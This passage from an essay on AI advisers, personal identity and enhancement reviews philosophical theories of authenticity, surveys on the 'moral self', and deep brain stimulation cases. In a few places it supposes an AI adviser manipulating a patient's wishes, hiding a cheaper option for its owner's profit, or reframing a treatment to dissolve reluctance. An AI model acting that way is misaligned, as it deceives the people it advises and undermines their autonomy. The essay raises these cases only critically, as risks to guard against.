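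### Asking whether the person identifies with the change

DeGrazia's alternative to a list is to ask how the person stands towards the change. He had already argued in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that people can be true to themselves while transforming themselves, because a self isn't just something waiting to be discovered. In his 2005 book *Human Identity and Bioethics*, which Bolt quotes, he defines autonomous action by three conditions:

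1. The person does the thing because she prefers to do it.
2. She has this preference because she identifies with it and wants to have it, or would if she thought about it.
3. Her identification doesn't come mainly from influences that she would consider alienating if she reflected carefully.

A project of self-creation that is autonomous is also authentic, on his view, as long as the person is honest about who she is.

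If Ruth has wanted to be bolder since before her illness, and still wants this after thinking about where the wish came from, the implant passes. If she wants it only because an AI adviser has spent weeks describing cautious people as failures, the third condition depends on whether she would reject that influence once she noticed it. DeGrazia gives a similar example, in which a woman's choice is neither autonomous nor authentic because she longs to look like a Barbie doll and is unaware of the sexist norms behind her longing.

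Bolt objects that DeGrazia gives moral weight only to numerical identity and so can't explain why changes in narrative identity matter to us. She draws on the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who lists four reasons people care about identity: responsibility for past actions, concern for one's own future, compensation for sacrifices, and survival. Schechtman thinks these depend on which actions and characteristics are really a person's own. Bolt's criticism is partly unfair, because DeGrazia can agree that a change in narrative identity is important and still say that the person is entitled to choose it. But it does show that the right to choose a change isn't all that matters, since losing friends was bad for the man with the electrodes even if he had every right to risk it.

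Her second objection is more damaging and uses DeGrazia's own example. A political party has brainwashed Chiang, who now wants to burn books and torture intellectuals. He understands what the party did to him and is grateful for it. DeGrazia chooses to judge the influence by Chiang's present attitudes rather than his earlier ones, so Chiang's desire to burn books counts as autonomous.

An AI that can change what Daniel cares about can also change what he would find alienating. If the AI only has to obtain his approval afterwards, it can do so by making the intervention strong enough. Requiring his approval beforehand as well would block cases like Chiang's, since he would presumably have been horrified by the plan. But Daniel would then have to judge a character he has never had, which is also a serious difficulty.

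Bolt prefers to look at how people came to have their values. She follows Insoo Hyun, who argues that values are inauthentic when people are compelled to have them. This can happen when someone is denied, for morally illegitimate reasons, reasonable alternatives that others with similar abilities have. The contented citizens of *Brave New World* might defend their values after careful reflection, but their society engineered those values and gave them no alternatives.

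Ruth has few alternatives left because other treatments failed, so Hyun's conditions don't count against her choice. They would count against it if the AI hid a milder setting from her because its owner earned more from the stronger one. The conditions are less useful against an AI that discloses every option and then argues very persuasively for one of them.

Bolt also thinks DeGrazia's theory can't explain some of DeGrazia's own worries. DeGrazia suspects that it may be wrong to change a core trait for a frivolous reason, such as having neurosurgery to become less intelligent because it would be funny, and suggests that this might show a lack of self-respect. But if the choice is autonomous, his test gives no grounds for objecting to it. Bolt adds Erik Parens's example of a pill that makes people feel they have intimate relationships when they don't. Someone could take it autonomously,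 but most people would still find it troubling.

She concludes that we need a richer idea of what it means to live authentically, but admits this is dangerous because people have often used such ideas to excuse overriding others' freedom. The danger is greater with an AI that advises millions of people, since one mistaken theory of the authentic life would affect all of them. As a more modest, practical step, she suggests that a doctor ask where a patient's wish came from and whether the patient had reasonable alternatives. An AI adviser could ask Ruth the same questions, though someone else should ask them if the AI may have shaped the wish.

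### Bostrom's seven conditions

Bostrom is also open to radical enhancement, but he says more than DeGrazia about what should stay the same. His seven conditions describe when the case for preserved identity is strongest, and he means narrative as well as numerical identity. They fall into three groups:

| Concerns | Condition | Ruth or Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | The change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing existing ones | Ruth may lose her patience for quiet work |
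| Traits | The new capacities leave the person able to use the old ones from time to time | Daniel could still teach fractions, even if they bored him |
| Traits | The person keeps their old memories and many basic desires and dispositions | Daniel may come to care about things he now finds empty |
| Relationships | The person keeps many of their old relationships and social connections | Daniel may outgrow some of his friends |
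| Process | The change happens gradually, over a long period | Technicians could raise Ruth's current slowly |
| Process | The person freely and competently chooses each step | Ruth would make the later choices in a mood that the implant had altered |
| Process | The change fits the person's life story and self-conception | Daniel may find this easier if he already sees himself as someone who loves learning |

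The last condition could go under traits, because whether a change fits someone's story depends partly on what the change is. It belongs with process because the same new trait can fit or not depending on how the person acquired it. Ruth could tell a story about recovering if she became bolder over a year in which she also went back to work and saw her friends. She would have much less of a story if she became bolder in one afternoon because a technician changed a setting.

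Bostrom thinks that a person could fail to meet some of the seven conditions and still keep enough of their identity for the change to be in their interest. He also thinks that we shouldn't hold technological changes to a stricter standard than migration, a change of career or religious conversion. An emigrant may leave most of their social connections behind, and a convert may give up many basic desires and break with the story they used to tell about themselves. An AI that required all seven conditions would have to advise against many religious conversions.

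Others, including *Beyond Therapy*, are more cautious about large changes. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of arguments about improving people's moral dispositions, reports that several authors consider drastic identity changes, but not mild or moderate ones, ethically problematic and typically a reason to stop the treatment. The review says people should be able to incorporate changes into their narrative, which is close to Bostrom's last condition.

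Commitments can give a person a further reason to refuse. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her most central preferences. One of these is that he not become posthuman (have capacities far beyond any that humans now have). Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him overall, even if he remained the same person and was cleverer and healthier. Bostrom thinks that few people have such commitments, and that greater abilities would help people keep most of their promises. The second claim seems right for Daniel's promise to finish a textbook, but less so for a promise to grow old with someone.

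The conditions provide no way to compare two interventions that each satisfy some of them. Counting how many conditions each intervention meets would be a poor method, because an enhancement could meet six and fail the one Daniel cares about most.

### A sum or a minimum

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), has proposed a way to combine such scores. He separates preferences about the world from identity preferences, which are about the sort of being one wants to be. For example, Daniel has a preference about the world if he wants somebody to understand black holes, and an identity preference if he wants to understand them himself.

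Armstrong thinks a weighted sum works well enough for many preferences about the world. He values reducing poverty and the risk of human extinction, and he would accept working on only one of them if that gave the best total. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but he would complain if maximising a total meant never doing one of them again. Identity preferences seem more fragile to him, because a large gain in one doesn't make up for nearly losing another. He suggests combining them with a soft minimum, a formula that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

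Suppose an AI has designed two versions of Daniel's enhancement and scored each from 0 to 10 on how well it preserves what he wants to keep:

| | Memory | Moral outlook | Relationships | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

An AI that added the scores would be indifferent between the two versions, although version 1 would leave Daniel with almost none of his moral outlook. If it compared their lowest scores instead, it would clearly prefer version 2.

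A soft minimum lies between the lowest score and the average. One form, which treats every trait as equally important, is a weighted average in which each score *x* has a weight proportional to e^(−*kx*). If *k* is 1, version 1 scores about 1.01 and version 2 scores 6. If *k* is 0.1, version 1 rises to about 4.6, and if *k* is 0, both score 6, the ordinary average. Choosing *k* therefore means deciding how much a high score for memory can offset a low score for conscience.

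This formula is flawed because raising a score can lower the total. With *k* at 1, raising version 1's memory score from 9 to 10 lowers its total from 1.009 to 1.007, because the score's weight falls faster than its value rises. A designer could avoid this by averaging the terms e^(−*kx*), taking the logarithm of the average and dividing by −*k*.

The choice of which traits to score matters more than the formula. Suppose Ruth's present life scores 9 for caution and 6 for friendships, and life with the implant would score 3 and 6. The minimum would fall from 6 to 3, so the AI would advise against the implant. But Ruth might also regard her capacity for enjoyment as part of who she is. If that scores 1 now and would score 7 with the implant, the minimum would rise from 1 to 3, and the AI would advise in favour of it. Using the minimum also means that losing a trivial trait, such as a taste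 for liquorice, could block an otherwise excellent treatment unless the AI gave that trait very little importance or left it out.

Armstrong would ultimately let the person's own view of these trade-offs decide. In a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said that a method for working out someone's preferences should stay close to the ones they start with. He is wary of methods that stop only when a person's values would lead them to approve of those same values, because the values could change greatly before then. He also expects an AI that is unsure what matters to a person to act cautiously and preserve anything that might be valuable until it knows more. This is good advice for Daniel, who can wait, but it could mean another year of depression for Ruth while the AI works out whether her caution is important.

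### Three rules applied to Ruth and Daniel

A designer could turn these ideas into a rule in three ways: protect the same traits for everyone, let each person choose which traits to protect, or disregard which traits change and test how the change comes about.

A fixed list that includes personality would stop the AI from offering Ruth her implant. If the designer removed personality from the list for her sake, the AI could turn Daniel from a gentle man into a ruthless one. An exception for illness wouldn't help much, because it is unclear which of Ruth's traits are symptoms.

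Letting people choose their own lists respects the differences between them. Daniel could protect his patience with slow pupils and leave his memory open to improvement. But Ruth would write her list while depressed. She might include her low expectations, which she thinks of as realism, and the AI would then protect a symptom. Or she might list nothing, because she sees nothing in herself worth keeping, and the AI would then have no traits to protect.

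A test of process needs no list of protected traits, but Daniel could pass it and still lose what he most values. He might accept forty small enhancements over ten years, understand each one, and approve of it both before and after, yet end up with contempt for people who think more slowly than he does, an attitude that would have disgusted him at the start. Each enhancement would pass because he had already changed a little by the time he judged it. For Ruth, the same test could be too strict. If her depression became so severe that she couldn't choose competently, no treatment would pass, including one that would restore her ability to choose.

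These rules fail in different cases, so an AI could use one to correct another. Before the first enhancement, Daniel could name a few things he wants to keep, and the AI could check each later stage against that list as well as ask whether he approves. It would detect the contempt even if he no longer minded it. Ruth's list could draw on what she cared about before she became ill, with help from her sister and her oldest friends. Somebody would still have to decide what the AI should do if, after forty steps, Daniel calls his old list naive.

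## What people regard as essential to who someone is

When an AI first meets Daniel, he hasn't told it which of his traits to keep, and it can't ask him about every one. It needs a short default list of changes to check unless he tells it otherwise. It could draw on philosophers' lists of protected traits or on experiments in which ordinary people judge which changes would make someone seem a different person.

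### Conscience before memory

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American adults. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who has a car accident in 2049. Surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with stored tissue. Depending on the version, Jim wakes up unchanged, or he has lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that the patient was "still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

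Jim's average rating was 2.3 when he was unchanged, 3.7 when he lost his memories, 3.7 when he lost his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience. Losing his conscience therefore raised the rating more than losing his memories did, although 4.8 is less than a point above the scale's neutral midpoint.

Three more experiments used different stories. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change. In another, 318 people imagined a man's soul moving into a new body and rated which traits would go with it. A further 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how far various changes would alter the friend's "true self". Moral traits had the highest average every time:

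| Story | Scale | Moral | Personality | Memory | Desires | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain transplant | 1–7 | 4.8 | not tested | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Pill | 0–100% | 60.7 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 37.7 |
| Soul | 1–7 | 4.7 | not tested | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Old friend | 0–100% | 62.3 | 45.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 | 29.7 |

In the remaining experiment, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose even the least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, in 58.5 per cent of its trials, but chose the most popular non-moral trait, creativity, in 46.6 per cent. Participants who didn't believe in souls or reincarnation gave much the same answers as those who did.

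The scores for individual traits are more useful to an AI than the averages. In the pill experiment, losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7, but losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53.4. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 18.9, and losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69.0. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity mainly through their connection with other people. An AI would miss this if it only counted the memories an intervention would erase.

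The categories' scores also overlap. Shyness, which the researchers classed as personality, scored 57.3, slightly more than politeness and cowardice, which they classed as moral. Ruth's guardedness resembles shyness, so an AI that checked only moral traits could overlook it.

Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people treat moral traits as most essential to who someone is because they keep track of one another largely to find good friends and partners. They also warn that people may judge themselves differently. If Daniel lost his memories, he might feel adrift in a way that mattered more to him than to his friends.

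### What relatives see

Jim is fictional, and few people have met anyone who lost only their conscience. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore used online support groups to recruit and survey 248 relatives and friends of real patients. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint; 114 had Alzheimer's disease; and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. About three quarters of the respondents described a spouse or partner.

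Respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient's moral and other traits had changed. They also answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated whether the patient was "still the same person underneath", and the averages were 4.22 for ALS, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so severity doesn't explain the difference.

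The researchers then fitted a model that estimates the effect of each change while holding the others constant. Each additional standard deviation of moral change was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more perceived loss of identity. Trouble with language had a small effect, 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality had no measurable effect.

The comparison with memory isn't quite fair, because the model used fifteen ratings to measure moral change and only one to measure memory loss. A single rating is usually noisier, which tends to make an effect look smaller. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the Alzheimer's patients alone and combined five memory ratings, the estimate for memory loss rose to 0.28, compared with 0.52 for moral change. The memory result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.097), but with only 114 patients, that is weak evidence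 that memory has no effect.

What counts as moral is also debatable. In the analysis of frontotemporal dementia alone, moral symptoms had an estimate of 0.80. The researchers counted apathy as one of these symptoms, although in the story about Jim they had treated losing all desire as separate from losing a conscience. However, they got similar results when they used the fifteen moral traits instead of symptoms.

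The survey also suggests that these judgments matter in practice, because they may affect relationships. Perceived loss of identity statistically accounted for the whole link between moral change and a worsening relationship. Causation could still run the other way, since a wife whose marriage has worsened may start to see her husband as a stranger. The researchers tested that order and found weaker effects, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

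The results suggest that Ruth's sister would be more likely to feel that Ruth was no longer the same person if the implant made her callous than if it made her talkative. Ruth's predicted impulsiveness could be a moral change or not, depending on what she does. Booking a sudden holiday is harmless enough, but reduced inhibition was one of the moral symptoms in the dementia survey, and Ruth might start repeating what her friends had told her in confidence.

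### Getting better and getting worse

Every patient in the survey had a disease, so it provides little evidence about people who improve. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) tested both improvement and deterioration. Gage was a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848, and friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". Historians dispute how much he changed, but philosophers often use the story to argue that a big enough change makes someone a different person.

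Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions of a story about a man named Phineas. In one, Phineas is extremely kind before an accident and extremely cruel afterwards, and in the other he changes from cruel to kind. Participants then rated whether they agreed more with Art, who thinks Phineas is one man who has changed, or with Bart, who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists. On a scale from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart), ratings averaged 3.26 for the decline and 2.61 for the improvement. The changes were the same size, so their direction explains the difference, but it was modest and both averages were closer to Art's view.

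A second experiment with 140 people used Parfit's young socialist, who fears losing his ideals. Tobia compared him with a young man who opposes socialism and later comes to want to give his land away. Ratings averaged 3.63 for the loss of socialist ideals and 2.85 for the gain. Calling the loss a decline requires a view about land reform, and a landowner might have called it an improvement and the gain a decline.

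The asymmetry can also affect what people think someone has a right to do. *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* (Tobia) describes a research volunteer, John, whose character changes after brain surgery and who then wants scientists to destroy the data they collected from him earlier. Participants were less willing to treat him as John, and so as entitled to withdraw the data, if he had become cruel (3.80) than if he had become kind (2.77). An AI that reasoned like this could deny patients control of their own records because their character had changed for the worse.

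One explanation is that people think others are good deep down, so they see a cruel man who turns kind as becoming himself. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* reports that this belief in a good true self also appears among Russians, and among Tibetan Buddhists, who deny that there is a self. This is some evidence that the belief isn't peculiar to Americans, but it doesn't test whether other cultures share the whole ranking of traits. A registered replication of a 2014 study of true selves complicates the explanation. *Reply to decision letter #372* reports that participants were no more likely to attribute bad changes than good ones to a person's "surface self" (47.6 against 47.4).

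People also think that moral improvement changes identity. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that good and bad moral changes both disrupted perceived identity more than memory loss did. In the pill experiment, curing someone of psychopathy scored 73.6, while removing their empathy scored 64.3. Those two changes may differ in size, so the scores don't contradict Tobia, but they count against treating moral improvement as leaving identity unchanged.

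### What people refuse to enhance

Deciding whether to take a drug oneself is closer to Daniel's position than judging Phineas is, because the person deciding has a personal stake. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs to enhance their own traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were.

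Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits in order of how fundamental people considered them, with reflexes and rote memory the least fundamental and social comfort, motivation, mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness the most. Carter (2015), in *Putting a Price on Empathy*, reports that only 13 per cent were willing to enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait.

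These results are hard to reconcile with Tobia's. If becoming kinder barely threatens identity, it's odd that so few people would take a pill to become kinder. Perhaps people judge a change in themselves differently from a change in Phineas, whom they see from outside. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that wanting more kindness means admitting to a lack of it. Another worried that a pill might make them kinder in every situation, including those where they were already kind enough. Neither commenter's explanation has much to do with preserving the self, so the AI couldn't conclude from a refusal alone that Daniel regards his present level of kindness as essential.

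The reluctance also depended on wording. When Riis and colleagues changed an advertising line to present the drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits. Carter points out that the researchers tested this with social comfort, so it might not work for kindness. Still, an AI adviser trying to persuade Daniel to accept the enhancement could tell him it would let him become who he really is, and his reluctance might disappear even though he had learned nothing new about the treatment.

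Ruth's implant would affect her mood, social comfort and probably self-confidence, which are all near the top of the list. But she is ill, and the participants were healthy. In *Moral attitudes and willingness to enhance and repair cognition with brain stimulation*, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2019) asked about both enhancement and repair. According to Drexel University's *Would You Zap Your Brain to Improve Your Memory?*, their surveys covered 16 functions, some "core" to identity, such as empathy, and some "peripheral", such as reflexes. People were most inclined to repair core functions in others. So the fact that a trait is fundamental can be a reason to restore it as well as a reason to leave it alone.

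### What respondents mean by "a different person"

Strohminger and Nichols present their 2014 experiments as a study of numerical identity. Yet they asked how much a person had changed, from 0 to 100 per cent, and on many theories numerical identity doesn't come in degrees. They reply that ordinary people do treat survival as a matter of degree. *One—But Not the Same* objects that "same person" judgments may not measure numerical identity. Someone who says Jim isn't Jim any more may only mean that his character has changed. This objection also applies to Tobia's work.

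Tobia's Art and Bart make the intended question clearer, because Bart thinks the original man is gone. But a participant could still move towards Bart to express dismay at the new Phineas. Tobia considers this possibility, comparing "no longer Gage" with "I am not myself today". He also notes that the cruel Phineas still seems to be his mother's son and to owe the same taxes. Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* connects Tobia's result with concepts that people apply by two standards at once. "Same person" may work like "scientist", since someone can have a job as a scientist but lack the curiosity of a true one.

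The objection is strong enough that an AI shouldn't use these experiments to decide whether Ruth would survive. It weakens them much less as evidence about whether other people would recognise her, because that question is about a change of character.

It is less clear which part of character respondents care about. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose suspect that Gage seems to be a different person because he lost his purpose, not because he became morally worse. If they are right, Ruth's loss of patience for the work she built her life around deserves more attention than the moral ranking would give it. In a symposium hosted by The Brains Blog, Jennifer Rowe asks whether people would be more willing to see Gage as the same person if he consciously embraced his new character. If so, identification affects how others see a person as well as how the person sees themselves.

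### Using the results as defaults

The main argument for using these results is that the AI needs an initial list of features to preserve. Designers who relied on their own intuitions, or a philosopher's, might protect intelligence and forget conscience. The moral ranking has better support, since it has appeared in several kinds of story and in a survey of real families. Even if these are only observers' judgments, they matter to the patient, because Ruth may lose her friends if they stop recognising her.

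But averages are a poor guide to one person. The standard deviation for shyness in the pill experiment was 29 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that spread comes from people using the scale differently, but much of it may be real disagreement about how much shyness matters. Most of the evidence is also American. In *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, Everett, Skorburg and Livingston question both how researchers measure identity and how far the moral effect generalises.

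People can also call someone else's trait "moral" because it is convenient for them. The fifteen moral traits in the dementia survey included obedience, humility and gratitude. Suppose a treatment for anxiety made a deferential woman start refusing her husband's demands. He might say she was no longer the woman he married, and an AI that protected the surveyed traits would count her new independence as damage.

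People's approval of a change causes a further problem if the AI turns these ratings into weights. It might score an intervention by taking the gain in welfare and subtracting a penalty for lost identity, based on surveys like Tobia's. A change that respondents approve of would then get a smaller penalty than an equally large one they dislike. But if the change is good for Daniel, the welfare gain already includes that benefit, so the AI would count it twice. It would also be least cautious about the changes respondents happened to admire.

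It is therefore safer to use these results as a list of questions than as weights or vetoes. Before offering Daniel the enhancement, the AI could check whether it would change how he treats people, whom he loves or which memories connect him to them, and then ask what he would add to the list. Daniel's answers should replace the default wherever the two differ. With Ruth, the AI would also ask about her work, since "likes routine" scored only 43.6 in the old-friend experiment and a default based on averages might leave it out.

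The AI should also ask about improvements. Tobia suggests adapting the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to check for bias. One considers an equal change in the opposite direction and asks whether the judgment about identity would differ. If the AI would warn Daniel that an enhancement might make him less forgiving, it should also tell him when one might make him more forgiving, because he may have decided years ago never to forgive the man who hurt his sister, and regard that as loyalty.

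## What deep brain stimulation shows about changes in personality

The people who rated Jim and Phineas were judging strangers in stories. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) involves real patients, who can describe the change themselves, and families who have to live with it. Doctors can also undo part of the change by adjusting a setting. Together, these features make DBS the best available guide to what might happen to Ruth.

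### Why the settings matter

The current comes from a stimulator under the skin of the chest. Nobody knows exactly how the stimulation relieves symptoms. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes one hypothesis, that the current inhibits the neurons around the electrode much as a surgical lesion would, but only while it flows. Clinicians can vary its strength, frequency and pulse length. When they switch it off, the effects can take up to a few hours to fade, and a few are permanent because inserting the electrodes scars the tissue.

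The same current can affect movement, mood and judgement. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons often target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Some patients become impulsive. One explanation, which Glannon mentions in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, is that stimulation there interferes with frontal areas that normally regulate deliberation. Changes can also be very fast. In *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD*, a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) recalled feeling negative and then "thriving" two minutes after the current came on.

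An AI that proposes "the implant" to Ruth is therefore proposing a range of settings, and she might be a rather different person at each. In case A, it predicted that the implant would probably lift her mood. Unless it has better evidence about patients like Ruth, it should say only that the implant might. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) cites two trials in treatment-resistant depression. In one, 3 of 15 patients had responded after 16 weeks of stimulation, compared with 2 of 14 who received sham stimulation. The other did find a difference between real and sham stimulation, and 40 per cent of its 25 patients responded.

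### A nursing home or a psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle et al., 2004) describes the most discussed case in this literature. A 62-year-old man in the Netherlands with advanced Parkinson's disease had been receiving stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus for three years. The stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement came back, but so did his Parkinson's symptoms, which were so severe that he couldn't leave his bed.

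No stimulation setting gave him both a sound mind and a working body. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the gap between too little stimulation and too much narrowed as the disease progressed. A prediction that was accurate in his first year would therefore have been wrong by his third.

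That left two options. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but reasonably able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

Asking him with the stimulation off was justified because only then could he understand both futures. This doesn't assume that the unstimulated man was the real one. He had also already lived through the mania, so he knew more about what he was choosing than Ruth would.

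Glannon answers the objection that a bedridden man will agree to anything that gets him out of bed. He says that the patient showed no obvious emotional impairment, and that even a depressed or desperate person can often understand a decision well enough to make it. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may instead have made his choice because he felt more authentic with the stimulator on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's reading of the case rather than on anything the patient said. His wish to move again is enough to explain his choice.

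His choice is still troubling because he competently chose a state in which he would no longer be competent to reconsider. Advance directives for dementia raise a similar problem, but dementia is gradual and irreversible, whereas this man's doctors could restore his judgement by turning a device down. Glannon concludes that they should offer to do so later and ask him again, though if he competently refused such reviews they would have to respect that. The offer seems right, because without it he could never say that he had made a mistake, and accepting it would mean a short spell of immobility.

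### When the patient is competent in both states

Suppose the Dutch patient had also been competent with the current on, and had given the opposite answer. Meier and D'Sa imagine a similar conflict in a woman whose stimulator controls her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She develops bowel cancer and has to choose between a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place and a harder one that might remove it. She feels able to face the harder operation only when the device is off. She understands everything in both states, so the surgeons can't use a test of competence to decide which answer to follow.

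Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer to ask such patients twice, once with stimulation on and once with it off. If a patient's answers differ, doctors could follow the one she gives in her usual state, since she will probably be in that state when she lives with the result. This works less well if her settings are likely to change. They could follow her latest answer, as the law now does, which gives her the most time to think but may depend on which setting her doctors needed at the time. Following her earliest answer would be just as arbitrary and give her the least time to think. They could also write down her reasons in each state, show them to her in the other, and see whether she can settle on one answer. Finally, they could redesign the treatment options until she gives the same answer in both states, but this might leave her with hardly any choice.

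They don't say which approach is best. Writing down her reasons looks the most informative. Their main practical objection is that this takes clinicians' time, which would matter less if an AI kept the record. The deeper problem would remain, because she would always read those reasons with the device either on or off, and neither state is neutral.

The check is also harder to use for Ruth. Meier and D'Sa warn that switching off a psychiatric patient's device may cause extreme distress or endanger the patient, and they insist that a competent patient may refuse this. Ruth's doctors could instead ask about her priorities before surgery and again at two or three tolerable settings.

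### What patients and families report

Treating the body successfully doesn't always make life easier. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006) assessed 29 patients before and 18 to 24 months after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, using standard scales and long, unstructured interviews. Movement improved markedly, quality of life improved, and thinking ability showed no significant change, but social adjustment did not improve. Marital conflicts occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and of the 16 patients who had been working before surgery, only 9 returned to work.

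One patient said "I feel like a machine". Another described the years of illness as a kind of sleep and spoke of now being ready to lead a different life. Remarks like these started much of the philosophical debate, but we can't tell from them how much of the change the stimulation caused. Parkinson's disease also strains marriages and ends careers among people without a stimulator, and the study followed only people who had the operation.

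*I Miss Being Me* (Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, 2017) reported in-depth interviews with 17 Parkinson's patients who had received DBS. Those who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves after it. This estrangement could be bad, with people feeling powerless and diminished, or good, with people feeling they had recovered parts of themselves that the disease had taken. So if a patient says "I don't feel like myself," it makes sense to ask which kind of estrangement they mean before turning the current down. The link with earlier alienation might help an AI predict who will need support, but the evidence for it is preliminary because it comes from only 17 people recalling how they had felt before surgery.

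The results for OCD are more positive. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients between 6 and 91 months after surgery and asked whether they had changed as a person, letting them decide what that meant. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. Some of the 13 initially said they were completely different and others said they hadn't changed at all, but both groups meant that they were now who they would have been without the illness.

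That is 72 per cent, but it would be a mistake to give Ruth that number, because the researchers deliberately picked a varied group, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who had unusual experiences or expressed themselves well. The patients had received cognitive behavioural therapy along with the stimulation.

After deep brain stimulation, a man the researchers call Adrian estimated that he had lost 95 per cent of his compulsions. He became open and spontaneous, and believed he was now the man he would have been if he hadn't fallen ill at 13. His wife was glad about the compulsions but felt that "This is not the man I married". He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he was annoying people. When his doctors tried other settings, the compulsions returned immediately. Adrian could barely remember being well, and his wife had married him when he was already ill, so neither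 had a healthy adult Adrian to compare him with.

Another patient, Janet, began to speak her mind and lost friends over it. She could no longer concentrate on a book, felt less creative as a painter, and cared less about the people around her. She disliked much of this, but she thought it was who she really was and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others. Respondents in the surveys of perceived identity would probably have counted her reduced concern for others as a serious loss of self. An AI that relied on those surveys would have told Janet she was less herself, although she believed she was more herself.

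De Haan and colleagues noticed that most of these patients had changed how they behaved towards others, while their convictions and outlook stayed much the same. The patients said aloud what they had previously only thought, which may be why so many recognised themselves. OCD patients also want treatment to change how they think and feel, whereas people with Parkinson's disease mainly want to move better. Ruth is closer to the OCD patients because she wants her mood to change, but she hasn't asked to become impatient with her work.

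*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, based on interviews with patients and carers, goes further and calls the term "personality changes" misleading, on the grounds that stimulation lets the self develop and flourish. That description fits most of de Haan and colleagues' patients, but not the woman who came out of surgery with a short temper. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 confirmed that the temper was new.

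### How strong is the evidence?

Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued in 2018 that ethicists had exaggerated concerns about personality changes after deep brain stimulation (DBS). According to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020), they thought the debate relied on limited evidence and on speculation about how often personality changes and whether DBS causes the change.

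They were largely right about frequency, which interview studies this small can't measure. If a complication affected 15 per cent of patients, a random sample of 18 would include no affected patients about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05), and these samples weren't random. Larger studies give some reassurance. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, finds the results on psychiatric effects ambiguous but notes that large series from experienced centres tend to report milder effects. *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?* grants that in many cases nobody notices any effect on the patient's self, but holds that there are enough exceptions to take seriously.

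Pugh replies that a change can matter morally even if it is rare and its cause is uncertain, and Gilbert and his co-authors agree that the issue remains important. In *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020), Bluhm, Cabrera and McKenzie object instead that philosophers have framed the problem too narrowly. They think dramatic cases such as mania raise different kinds of concern from those an ordinary patient faces. An AI that learned about DBS from the ethics literature would read about the Dutch patient repeatedly. It might then prepare Ruth for mania but not mention that she could start arguing with her sister.

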